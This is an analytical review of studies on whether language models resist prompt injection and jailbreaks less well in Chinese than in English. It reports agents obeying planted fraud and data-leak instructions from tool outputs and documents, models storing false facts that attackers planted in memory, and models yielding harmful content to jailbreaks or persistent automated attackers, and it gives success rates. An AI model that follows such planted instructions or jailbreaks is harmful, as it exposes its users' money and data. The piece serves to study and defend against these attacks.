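An injected command can be in a different language from the document around it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by keeping their attacks in English and varying only the documents. They used 200 documents, mostly BBC news articles, with ten in each of 20 languages, including simplified Chinese.

The assistants in this test keep facts about the user in a persistent memory for later conversations. An attack counted as successful if the assistant stored the attacker's false fact. Such a fact can do damage long after the document is gone, for example by steering a later purchase towards one brand. None of the models had any added defence.

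| Model | Fake customer review | Text refined by automated search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

The published rates pool all 20 languages, but they still give a minimum number of successful attacks in Chinese for the two GPT models. GPT-5.5 resisted only one of the 200 refined attacks, so at least nine of the ten in Chinese documents succeeded. For GPT-5.4, at least eight did. For the other models, almost any result in Chinese is consistent with the pooled figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, resisted 68 attacks, which could include all ten in Chinese documents or none.

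The mismatch in language did not protect the GPT models from English instructions planted in Chinese news stories. The test included no Chinese instructions, so it did not measure whether the models would obey them, but it does show that an attacker may not need to write instructions in Chinese.

In practice, attackers seem to write most planted instructions in English, even on pages in other languages. Chen and colleagues recorded the language of both the page and the planted instruction for 38,675 attacked pages, most of them built around instructions from live websites. Of these pages, 1,486 were in Chinese, but only 340 of the instructions were in Chinese, compared with 34,457 in English. In 24.4% of cases the instruction and the page had no language in common, usually because an English instruction was on a page in another language.

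The count may understate how common Chinese instructions are. The pages came from a browser agent in real use, and its users may visit few Chinese sites. The researchers picked out suspicious pages with a classifier and a set of text patterns, which may miss more attacks in Chinese than in English. Even so, English instructions on pages in other languages are common enough that an all-Chinese test would miss a frequent kind of attack.

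Other researchers change the language of the user's request. *MAPS*, a benchmark from May 2025, translates 805 agent tasks into eleven languages, including Chinese, while keeping the surrounding environments fixed. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted misleading variable names in program files to make coding agents write insecure code. When the developer's request was in traditional Chinese rather than English, the attack's average success rate rose from 22.3% to 27.7%, though it fell for some agents. The files contained no instructions for the agents to follow, so this is at most a hint that the user's language can affect how a model treats material from outsiders.

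### Agents that work entirely in Chinese

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran agents through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Mandarin. The user's request, the tools and the planted instructions were all translated. The testers did not name the two models. Model A is large and closed, while Model B is smaller and open, and Model B's developer does not list Chinese among the languages it supports.

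In 38 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmless and a tool returned text containing a malicious instruction. Thirteen of these tasks involved fraud, such as sending the user's money to a stranger, and 25 involved leaks of private data. An agent passed if it ignored or refused the planted instruction. It failed if it carried out any part of that instruction or refused the user's harmless request.

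Human annotators could mark a run as impossible to assess, for instance after a technical breakdown. The report's formula still counts these runs in the total, which lowers the pass rate. An agent that crashed or refused to do anything would score as badly as one that gave away the user's money, so a failed run doesn't necessarily mean that the attack succeeded.

The number of passes in brackets follows from the published percentages.

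| Planted instruction | Model | Passed in English | Passed in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (13 tasks) | A | 31% (4) | 8% (1) |
| Fraud (13 tasks) | B | 23% (3) | 8% (1) |
| Data leak (25 tasks) | A | 84% (21) | 56% (14) |
| Data leak (25 tasks) | B | 4% (1) | 20% (5) |

Across both kinds of task, Model A passed 25 of 38 in English and 15 in Chinese. Model B passed four in English and six in Chinese. The report's section on Mandarin concludes that both models are more vulnerable in Chinese, especially to fraud. That conclusion is reasonable for Model A, but for Model B it is based on two fraud tasks and doesn't account for a larger improvement in Chinese on data leaks.

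Model B may have improved in Chinese without becoming more careful. The annotators saw agents miss tool calls or take different steps in Chinese, and an agent can't carry out a planted instruction if it skips the call that returns it or misunderstands the text. Model B also often failed with technical errors, some of them in the data-leak tasks, which could have lowered its score in either language.

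The same doubts apply to Model A's decline. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. Each model attempted each task only once per language. The labels were also less certain in Chinese. Across all the data-leak tasks, including those without a planted instruction, two language models used as graders disagreed with the human annotators 52% and 65% of the time, compared with 20% and 34% in English. Still, the drop from 21 passes to 14 on data leaks is the best evidence so far that a capable agent may resist planted instructions less well when it works in Chinese.

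Results for Model B in other languages are inconclusive about whether poor understanding protects it. In Swahili it passed 12 of the 25 data-leak tasks, far more than in English, which fits the idea. But in Telugu, another language its developer doesn't list, it passed only 5% of all the tasks with planted instructions. Different teams labelled the two languages, so some of the difference may come from the labelling. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) reports that one in 16 attacks succeeded with Tamil prompts and five in 16 with English ones, but warns that its counts are too small to compare languages.

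### Models released since mid-2026

Recent tests of planted instructions include the newest models but provide little evidence about Chinese. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but their main results combine all languages, and fewer than 1% of the planted instructions are in Chinese. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses only English. Dong and colleagues studied the Chinese model Kimi K3 but ran their Chinese-language experiment only on the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

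The closest evidence comes from a related attack in *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a swindler could deceive a personal agent that handles its user's money and data. The swindler, played by the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, messaged the agent while posing as someone such as the user's wife, and supplied forged documents, images and websites. An attack counted as successful if the agent actually lost money or leaked sensitive information in the simulated apps. As with a planted instruction, the attacker is an outsider with no authority over the agent, but the swindler persuades the agent over many messages instead of hiding a command in a document.

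| Model | Attacks that succeeded in Chinese | Attacks that succeeded in English | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.7% | 22.6% | +14.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 29.1% | 18.8% | +10.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0% | 10.3% | +7.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.7% | 17.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9% | 5.1% | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.8% | 34.2% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.7% | 13.4% | −1.7 |

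On average, attacks succeeded 23.3% of the time in Chinese and 17.4% in English. However, the 316 Chinese tasks are not translations of the 292 English ones. They involve different scams, apps and personal relationships, so the Chinese scams may have been better. DeepSeek V4 Pro may also deceive more convincingly in Chinese.

Harder scams alone may not explain the pattern in the last column. The four models with the largest differences all come from Chinese companies, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about equally well in both languages. It would be odd for Chinese companies to neglect safety training in Chinese, but their models may be better at handling the local apps and customs in the Chinese tasks, and so more able to complete a fraudulent payment. He and colleagues did not test this explanation, and seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

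Adding five explicit safety rules to GPT-5.6-Sol's system prompt cut the success rate from 34.8% to 10.8% in Chinese and from 34.2% to 14.0% in English. For MiniMax-M3, the same rules lowered the rate from 18.0% to 13.0% in Chinese but left it about the same in English, at 11.3% compared with 10.3%. At least for these two models, the rules worked no worse in Chinese than in English.

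## Harmful requests asked in Chinese and in English

When a harmful request comes from the user, the model has to refuse it because of its content, ideally in any language. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers who put the same harmful requests to chat models in both languages usually got harmful answers more often in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for plain requests and often larger with a jailbreak, and it varied a lot between models. A 2026 test of newer models working as agents found no clear gap.

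### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 315 harmful requests in English and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. They sent the requests to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to GPT-4. They translated the answers into English with Google Translate and used GPT-4 to label each one safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). In a pilot with 15 requests in 30 languages, GPT-4's labels had closely matched those of human judges.

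The researchers then repeated the test, adding a popular jailbreak text from the internet to each request. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Language of the request | ChatGPT, plain | GPT-4, plain | ChatGPT, with jailbreak | GPT-4, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Chinese | 2.2% | 3.5% | 81.3% | 41.9% |
| Bengali | 28.3% | 12.7% | 83.2% | 38.4% |
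| Average of the nine | 10.2% | 6.0% | 80.9% | 40.7% |

For plain requests, Chinese was the safest of the nine non-English languages with ChatGPT, and only Italian was safer with GPT-4. The paper's main finding, that the models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, is therefore a poor guide to how they respond in Chinese. In Chinese, ChatGPT gave seven unsafe answers out of 315 and GPT-4 gave eleven, compared with two and three in English.

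ChatGPT's gap between Chinese and English was probably real, though small. Counts this low could be due to chance, but when the researchers let ChatGPT vary its answers at random and ran the test three times, an average of 4.0% of its Chinese answers were unsafe, compared with 0.4% of its English answers.

With the jailbreak, Chinese was no longer much safer than the other foreign languages. The gap between Chinese and English grew to 9 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for GPT-4, both too large to attribute to chance with 315 requests. The jailbreak text stayed in English, so these messages mixed two languages. When Deng and colleagues translated the jailbreak too, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate across the nine languages fell from 80.9% to 58.7%. It fell least in the high-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT didn't fully understand the jailbreak when it was translated into the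 lower-resource languages.

Both models nearly always refused the plain Chinese requests and gave no invalid answers to them, whereas more than a tenth of their answers in Javanese were invalid. Poor understanding of the language therefore can't explain much about the results in Chinese.

If an attacker had tried each plain request in all nine languages, ChatGPT would have given at least one unsafe answer to 44.8% of the requests, and GPT-4 to 27.3%. With only Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the figures would have been 10.8% and 5.7%.

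Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training, showed the opposite pattern. It gave unsafe answers to 57.1% of the plain requests in English but only 15.2% in Chinese, and hardly any of its Chinese answers were invalid. It was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Deng and colleagues blame the disorderly mix of languages in that data. Whatever the cause, differences between languages do not always come from English safety training failing to carry over.

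### Thirty-two questions and 38,400 answers

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared only Chinese and English, but in more depth. They wrote or borrowed 32 harmful questions on six subjects, including illegal activities, privacy and sexual content, and translated them by hand. Each question had six versions: the plain question, an attack that combined four jailbreak techniques, and four versions of that attack that each left out one technique. Each prompt was entirely in Chinese or entirely in English.

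The researchers sent each of the 384 prompts 25 times to each of four models, which produced 38,400 answers. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Two bilingual researchers read each answer, and a third settled their disagreements. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained concrete harmful content. The researchers did not calculate how often the two readers agreed. They call the attacks prompt injections in the abstract, but the attacks were jailbreaks.

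In this table of success rates, "best version" means whichever of the six versions worked most often against that model in that language.

| Model | Full attack, Chinese | Full attack, English | Plain question, Chinese | Plain question, English | Best version, Chinese | Best version, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 32.2% | 6.6% | 0% | 55.9% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 69.1% | 15.3% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 69.1% |
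| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.6% | 79.1% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 94.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen-Max | 89.3% | 79.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 89.3% | 79.7% |

According to the abstract, Chinese prompts "consistently" succeeded more often than English ones. Gemini's results under the full attack contradict this. Chinese had the higher success rate in 21 of the 24 comparisons across all six versions and four models. Two of the exceptions were for Gemini, and the third was a near tie for Qwen-Max.

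Gemini's gap also changed with the wording. Depending on which technique was missing, English prompts worked 14 points better or Chinese prompts worked 38 points better on the same 32 questions. Giving a single figure for the gap between Chinese and English therefore makes little sense for such a model. But an attacker would use the best version, and that worked better in Chinese against all four models, by 10 to 21 points.

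The English figures may contain errors. Another table in the paper breaks down the full attack's results by subject. If the six subjects had 10, 4, 8, 6, 1 and 3 questions, a split that fits the published percentages, the Chinese figures in that table reproduce all four overall rates, but the English figures imply about 55% for both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, instead of 69.1% and 79.1%. Gemini's English rate was 74% or lower in five of the six subjects, which is hard to reconcile with 79.1% overall. The main table also gives Gemini the same English rate for a version of the attack without one of its techniques, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong place. If the breakdown by subject is right, the full attack's success rate against Gemini was about 22 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English, and the abstract's "consistently" is more accurate than the main table suggests.

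### Chinese models were not safer in Chinese

The full attack in Chinese worked more often against the Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, than against either American model, even though both scored very well on general tests of Chinese. It also worked better against the two Chinese models in Chinese than in English.

Of the four models, Qwen-Max had the lowest rate of harmful answers to plain questions in Chinese, at 1.3%, but the highest rate under the full attack, at 89.3%. Alibaba had evidently trained it to refuse such questions in Chinese, but the jailbreak usually got past the refusals. A test with plain questions alone would have ranked it as the safest model in Chinese.

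Huang and colleagues suggest two explanations for these results. The one that fits more easily is that developers have more and better safety data in English, though the experiment doesn't test this. The other, that safety training misses the euphemisms and sound-alike words of the Chinese internet, is unlikely because questions translated from English contain few of them.

### Why 25 repeats do not replace more questions

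A chat model can give different answers to the same prompt, so repeating a question is sensible. It shows how reliably the model fails on that question, but says little about how the model would do on other questions. The uncertainty in a success rate depends on both:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) ÷ (n × m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ]

Here p is the success rate, n is the number of questions, m is the number of repeats, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are across repeats. It is 0 if those answers are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if each question always succeeds or always fails.

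For GPT-4o's 38.5% in Chinese, n is 32 and m is 25. If ρ were 0, the 800 answers would count as independent, and the standard error would be 1.7 points. At ρ = 0.5, it would be 6.2 points. At ρ = 1, m cancels out of the formula, and the standard error would be 8.6 points, the same as if the researchers had asked each question once.

At least some results look close to ρ = 1. Under the full attack in Chinese, the average success rate against Gemini on privacy was 30.7%, but the median was zero. If that subject had three questions, Gemini must have given no harmful answers to two of them and 23 harmful answers in 25 attempts to the third. The 75 answers would then provide little more information than three independent observations.

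GPT-4o's gap of 6.3 points between Chinese and English equals the effect of two of the 32 questions switching from always failing to always succeeding. The gap is probably less uncertain than either rate alone, because the questions were the same in both languages. Questions that are hard to get answered in English are likely to be hard in Chinese too, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. A question-by-question comparison would show how much this reduces the uncertainty.

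Chinese came out ahead in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the comparisons are not independent because they all used the same 32 translations. If those translations sounded milder in Chinese, every comparison would shift in the same direction. In the paper's example pair of prompts, the English mentions "bloody self-harm", while the Chinese lacks both "bloody" and the word for harm. This may only be a printing error. An automated check of the translations gave an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1, but it might not catch a single missing word that strongly affects whether a model refuses.

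The older experiment is stronger in this respect. Deng and colleagues asked 315 questions once each, so their figure of 41.9% for GPT-4 in Chinese has a standard error of about 2.8 points, even though they collected fewer than half as many answers as the newer experiment.

### The joint government test in Mandarin

The ten-language test by public bodies from several countries used even more prompts. Vij and colleagues gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and published the results without identifying which model each set came from. The test had 448 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, some of them harmless, in addition to the category that combined jailbreaks and prompt injections. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

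On average across the languages, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. The models did somewhat better in English than in Mandarin overall, but on privacy, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B.

In Mandarin, the two models gave acceptable answers to 65% and 67% of the prompts in the combined category. They resisted three kinds of attack less than half the time: prompts with many examples, prompts that repeat a token, and prompts that manipulate the format of the answer. Many prompts in this category are attempts to make the model reveal a password or break some other rule, so a failure often does no wider harm. The 65% and 67% therefore do not measure how often the models refuse dangerous requests.

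For the other subjects, the section on Mandarin gives refusal rates of 44% and 23% for the two models on one set of prompts, and 73% and 58% on another. A low rate isn't necessarily bad, because a model can point the user towards something legal without refusing outright. The annotators also describe failures that refusal rates don't measure. For example, both models objected to taking revenge on drug buyers who hadn't paid, but neither objected to selling the drugs.

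Vij and colleagues also compared the human annotators with a language model that graded the same answers. The two disagreed on 10.6% of answers in Mandarin, 18.9% in Japanese and no more than 5% in English. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning. This mistake makes a model look safer than it is. If automated graders make it more often in Chinese than in English, a study that relies on them will underestimate the gap between the languages.

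Human graders can also create a gap between languages. When a model repeated a password that was already in the prompt, the annotator for Chinese counted the attack as successful and the annotator for English did not. But across the languages, more than 80% of the mismatches with English arose because the model gave a different answer. Apart from a few checks, the testers ran each language only once, so some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

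### Agents facing a persistent user

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, each worded four ways. One task is to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. An automated attacker broke each task into smaller steps, posed as someone with an innocent reason, and changed its approach when the agent refused. It could try up to ten plans, with up to ten messages for each.

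Persistence helped the attacker, most of all against Qwen3-Next. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 after a single request in English and 72.7 against the persistent attacker. GPT-5.1 went from 24.3 to 34.1 and Gemini 3 Flash from 45.9 to 50.9.

The researchers repeated the attacks on these three models in Chinese and five other languages. To compare languages, they looked at how soon a plan succeeded:

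hazard ratio = chance that the next plan succeeds in Chinese, if all earlier ones failed ÷ the same chance in English

A ratio above 1 means the agent complies sooner in Chinese. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.76 to 1.20 for Qwen3-Next, 0.73 to 1.38 for GPT-5.1 and 0.84 to 1.29 for Gemini 3 Flash. All three include 1, so none of the models was clearly easier or harder to misuse in Chinese.

The other languages had no common pattern either. Gemini 3 Flash complied sooner in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next took longer to comply in Hindi and Telugu. Talokar and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next often used its tools imperfectly in those languages, so it did much of the harmful work without producing what the attacker wanted. The delay was therefore not necessarily due to greater caution.

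These results do not rule out a difference between the two languages. The interval for GPT-5.1 allows for a chance of success anywhere from about a quarter lower in Chinese to more than a third higher. The three models also scored 3 to 5 points lower in Chinese than in English on harmless versions of the tasks. This small loss of competence could hide a small increase in compliance with harmful requests, but it could hardly hide a gap of 15 or 20 points.

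Several things could explain why this result differs from the earlier ones. The models are newer, the tasks require actions as well as words, and the attacker is much more flexible. Someone who can try ten plans may well find one that works in either language, so changing the language would add little. The 2023 results offer some support for this last explanation, since adding a jailbreak removed most of the differences among the nine foreign languages, although English stayed safer than most of them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the new models the old single questions in Chinese and English.

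The agent study found one defence that worked about equally well in both languages, a short set of safety instructions in the system prompt. With a limit of five plans per task, these instructions reduced Qwen3-Next's harmful work by 38.9% in English and 38.2% in Chinese. They also lowered its score on harmless tasks by 5.7% in each language.

### What Anthropic reports for Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model released in September, reports safety tests using single harmful requests on 16 subjects in seven languages, including Mandarin. The answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the one Anthropic uses on its website. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

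These rates combine all seven languages, but they still put an upper limit on the rate for Mandarin. If each language had the same number of requests and every harmful answer on the website was in Mandarin, about 3.3% of the Mandarin answers would have been harmful (0.47% × 7). Without the system prompt, the same calculation gives a limit of 37%, which is too high to be of much use.

The card also helps rule out that Claude achieves this by refusing everything in Chinese. Overall, it refused 0% of harmless requests without the system prompt and 0.34% on the website, so the rate in Mandarin on the website could be at most about 2.4%. All of these tests used single requests, so they are comparable to the plain questions in the earlier studies, not to the jailbreaks.

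According to an outside summary (*Section 8*) of the card for an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, 97.84% of that model's answers to harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences across the same seven languages. Anthropic has since upgraded the models again (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

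## How much of the measured gap is due to language

A model can give more harmful answers in Chinese than in English for reasons that have little to do with either language. The translator may have changed the meaning of the request, or the grader may judge answers less accurately in one language. The model may also misunderstand the request and give a useless answer, which the test counts as safe. Some differences are also due to chance, because a model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time.

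Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They found that the model and the particular request predict whether an answer will be harmful far better than the language does.

### Translation errors can widen or narrow the gap

A bad translation can make a model look less safe than it is. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) tested five models with 100 harmful requests in each of the EU's 24 official languages. A check of 19 requests that got an answer in Latvian found that two had become harmless in translation. The test counted the answers to those two as failures, although answering them was correct.

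A bad translation can also protect a model by garbling the attack. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared Google Translate with human translators in attacks spread over several messages. Human translators raised the success rate by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu, two South African languages. The paper concludes that poor machine translation, rather than better safety, had kept the rates low. But a person may also adapt the conversation as it goes along, so translation quality may not explain the whole increase.

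### Graders can create a gap

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared harm labels for 163 answers in Igbo, a Nigerian language, with labels for translations of the same answers. In Igbo, 46.6% of the answers were labeled harmful, compared with 57.1% in translation. The labels differed for 45 answers, of which 31 were labeled harmful only in translation and 14 only in Igbo. The measured harm rate therefore differed by about 10 points even though the models' answers were the same. Graders probably do better in Chinese than in Igbo, though in the joint government test they disagreed with people more often in Mandarin than in English.

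A gap that is too large to be due to chance can still depend on how the answers were graded. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 harmful answers to 375 requests across five other languages (9.3%). If its true rate in English were also 9.3%, the chance of getting 75 safe answers would be less than one in a thousand. But a small grading model labeled all the answers. In one set of 25 Yoruba requests, it labeled six answers (24%) harmful, and no Yoruba speaker checked them.

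### Some answers are safe only because the model is confused

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tests Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, on harmful requests that mix languages. About 30% of its answers were confused, neither refusing nor clearly helping. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the model would have scored 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the requests.

Misunderstanding can also make an answer less useful to an attacker without turning it into a refusal. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) covers attacks that wrap a request in a long role-play. Even when Llama-3.1-8B complied, its answers scored 51 out of 100 for harmfulness outside English and 73 in English. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 55 and 73. The paper attributes this to the models following long role-plays less competently in other languages.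 The researchers also cut off every answer at 768 tokens. Many languages need more tokens than English to say the same thing, so the limit cut more content from the non-English answers and lowered their scores further.

Chinese can look more dangerous than it is when compared with low-resource languages, because prompts in those languages are more likely to confuse the model. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that jailbreaks generally worked better on small models in high-resource languages, including Chinese, than in low-resource ones such as Swahili, and it warns against reading the low success rates in Swahili as safety. Model confusion matters less when comparing Chinese with English, since even in 2023 ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave no incoherent answers to plain Chinese requests.

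### A formula that separates the causes

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design. A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the student was weak or the question was hard, but an examiner with many students' answers to many questions can estimate both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty. Here the models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

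Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, mostly small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1-mini. They used the 315 requests that Deng and colleagues had collected in English, Chinese and eight other languages. They ran most models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting answers, about 1.9 million in total.

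Collecting ten answers to each request reduces the effect of chance. In a simulation where a single trait determined safety, that trait accounted for 24% of the variation with one answer per request and 73% with ten.

The formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as x increases.

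| Symbol | Meaning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | The model |
| δ | How much safer the model is in this language than in English (negative if less safe) | The model and the language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | The request |
| γ | How much harder requests in general are in this language | The language |
| τ | How much harder this particular request is in this language, beyond γ | The request and the language |
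| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | The request |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

In an invented example, a model has θ = 0.92 and a request has α = 1 and β = −1.5. In English, the number inside σ is 0.92 + 1.5 = 2.42, so the model answers safely 92% of the time. The request is then translated into a language with γ = 0.2, where this particular request is especially hard, with τ = 0.58. If δ is still zero, the number falls to 1.64 and the share of safe answers to 84%, so harmful answers become twice as common. The values of θ and τ are realistic, since 0.92 was the average θ in the study and 0.58 was the average τ for badly translated requests.

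A model with δ = −0.78 and no other language effect would also be safe 84% of the time, so a single rate can't identify the cause, but the pattern across all models and requests can. If one model does worse on every request in Chinese, the cause is δ. If every model does worse on every request in Chinese, the cause is γ, and if every model does worse on one particular request in Chinese, the cause is τ.

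The method also needs a fixed point to separate γ from τ, because adding 0.1 to γ and subtracting 0.1 from every τ would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. This selection is imperfect. In a simulation with realistic values, half of all requests had a language effect, and 27% of the chosen ones did too. The estimates also depend on the baseline language. When the researchers replaced English with another language, only about half of the 100 largest values of τ remained in the top 100.

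### The same language effect can look small or large

In the example, the language effects lowered the number inside σ by 0.78 and the share of safe answers by 8 percentage points. For a harder request that the model handles safely 50% of the time in English, the same 0.78 would lower the share to 31%. The gap in percentage points therefore depends on how hard the requests are, even if the language effects stay the same.

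In the 2023 results from Deng and colleagues, adding a jailbreak made the gap between Chinese and English several times larger in percentage points. But if we treat each set of requests as a single request with α = 1, the gap inside σ shrank from about 1.3 to 0.5 for ChatGPT and from 1.3 to 0.6 for GPT-4. The jailbreak may therefore have brought both models close to the point where a small shift inside σ changes many answers, without making Chinese any weaker relative to English. The figures for plain requests come from only 2 to 11 harmful answers each, so the shrinkage is uncertain.

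### Language alone predicts very little

Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their results and tried to predict them from the rest. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information used for the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.529 |
| Model | 0.701 |
| Model and language | 0.711 |
| Formula without τ | 0.887 |
| Full formula | 0.939 |

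Language alone predicted the outcome barely better than guessing, and it added almost nothing once the chat model was known. The rise from 0.887 to 0.939 shows that language matters more for particular requests. Even so, language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, and the rest was specific to individual requests.

The researchers also held out one language at a time. The formula scored 0.875 on average, using only estimates for the models and requests from the other nine languages. It scored lower, 0.834, when they held out a whole model family. A simple table of how often other models failed on each request in each language scored 0.863.

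Language could still matter for safety despite these scores. When harmful answers are rare, changing the language could double their number, even though knowing the language would do little to help predict whether any single answer is harmful.

### In some models, English is the least safe language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest rate of harmful answers of all ten languages. If the languages were equally safe and the configurations independent, chance would produce about six. But the 22 are far from independent, because they are all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Counting one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models.

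Grok matters most here because it gave by far the most harmful answers, especially in its versions without reasoning. DeepSeek's overall rate of harmful answers was only about 3%, so its differences between languages must be small in absolute terms. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the usual account of English-centred safety training predicts.

Grok might have seemed safer in low-resource languages only because it didn't understand the requests, so Zhang and colleagues used another model to check its answers for signs of misunderstanding.

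| Language | Answers that showed misunderstanding | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Misunderstanding affected 2.2% of the answers in the three low-resource languages, far too few to explain the gap. Some of the check's flags must be false, because it flagged 288 answers in English, which Grok surely understands. The check also treated every refusal of a harmful request as real, even though a model could refuse after recognising one alarming word and missing the rest. Zhang and colleagues read 300 requests to the affected configurations, each with its answer, and found detailed help in English but short refusals in low-resource languages.

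A repeat of the study used XSafety, a different set of requests that other researchers had translated with Google Translate. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. The matching number is partly a coincidence, because these 22 included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than the first 22. The reversal therefore occurs on more than one set of requests, but a model can show it on one set and not on another.

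Other researchers have found similar reversals. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that English was the safest language for the open models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet. The tests by Neuwinger and colleagues also show that the direction depends on the model, since Llama complied more often in English and Olmo more often after translation.

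Zhang and colleagues do not know why this happens, but suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently. Another possibility is that translation weakens requests written by English speakers, which would lower the rates in every other language. The researchers consider this unlikely because it should affect all models, whereas the reversal depends on the model family. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a model that complies with many English requests has a compliance rate that can fall further when the wording is weaker.

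### How much translation quality explains

Native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from one to five. They rated 40 as one or two, meaning poor or unintelligible, and found noticeable problems in another 66, even though native speakers had made the translations.

Across all nine languages, the correlation between τ and automated scores of translation quality was about −0.10, so translation quality explained roughly 1% of the variation in τ. The correlation with human ratings was weaker, at −0.01. Yet the average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. The correlations were weak despite this difference because only 4% of the translations were poor. Poor translations therefore have little effect on a language's average, but they can badly distort the result for a single request.

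Among the 50 largest values of τ, Zhang and colleagues found six serious mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Four were in Bengali and two in Chinese. In the Bengali translation, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about how to warm it up. In the Chinese translation, a request about drugging someone's drink became a question about how to drink it secretly. These errors made the models look less safe, presumably because the models answered the milder questions and the grader still counted some of the answers as harmful.

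One bad item can also distort conclusions about a whole type of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest values of τ cluster in physical crimes such as theft. But the hot-wiring request accounts for at least 8 of the 18 theft entries among the top 100. Without that request's entries, the average τ for theft drops from 4.0 to about 2, which is lower than for most other types of harm.

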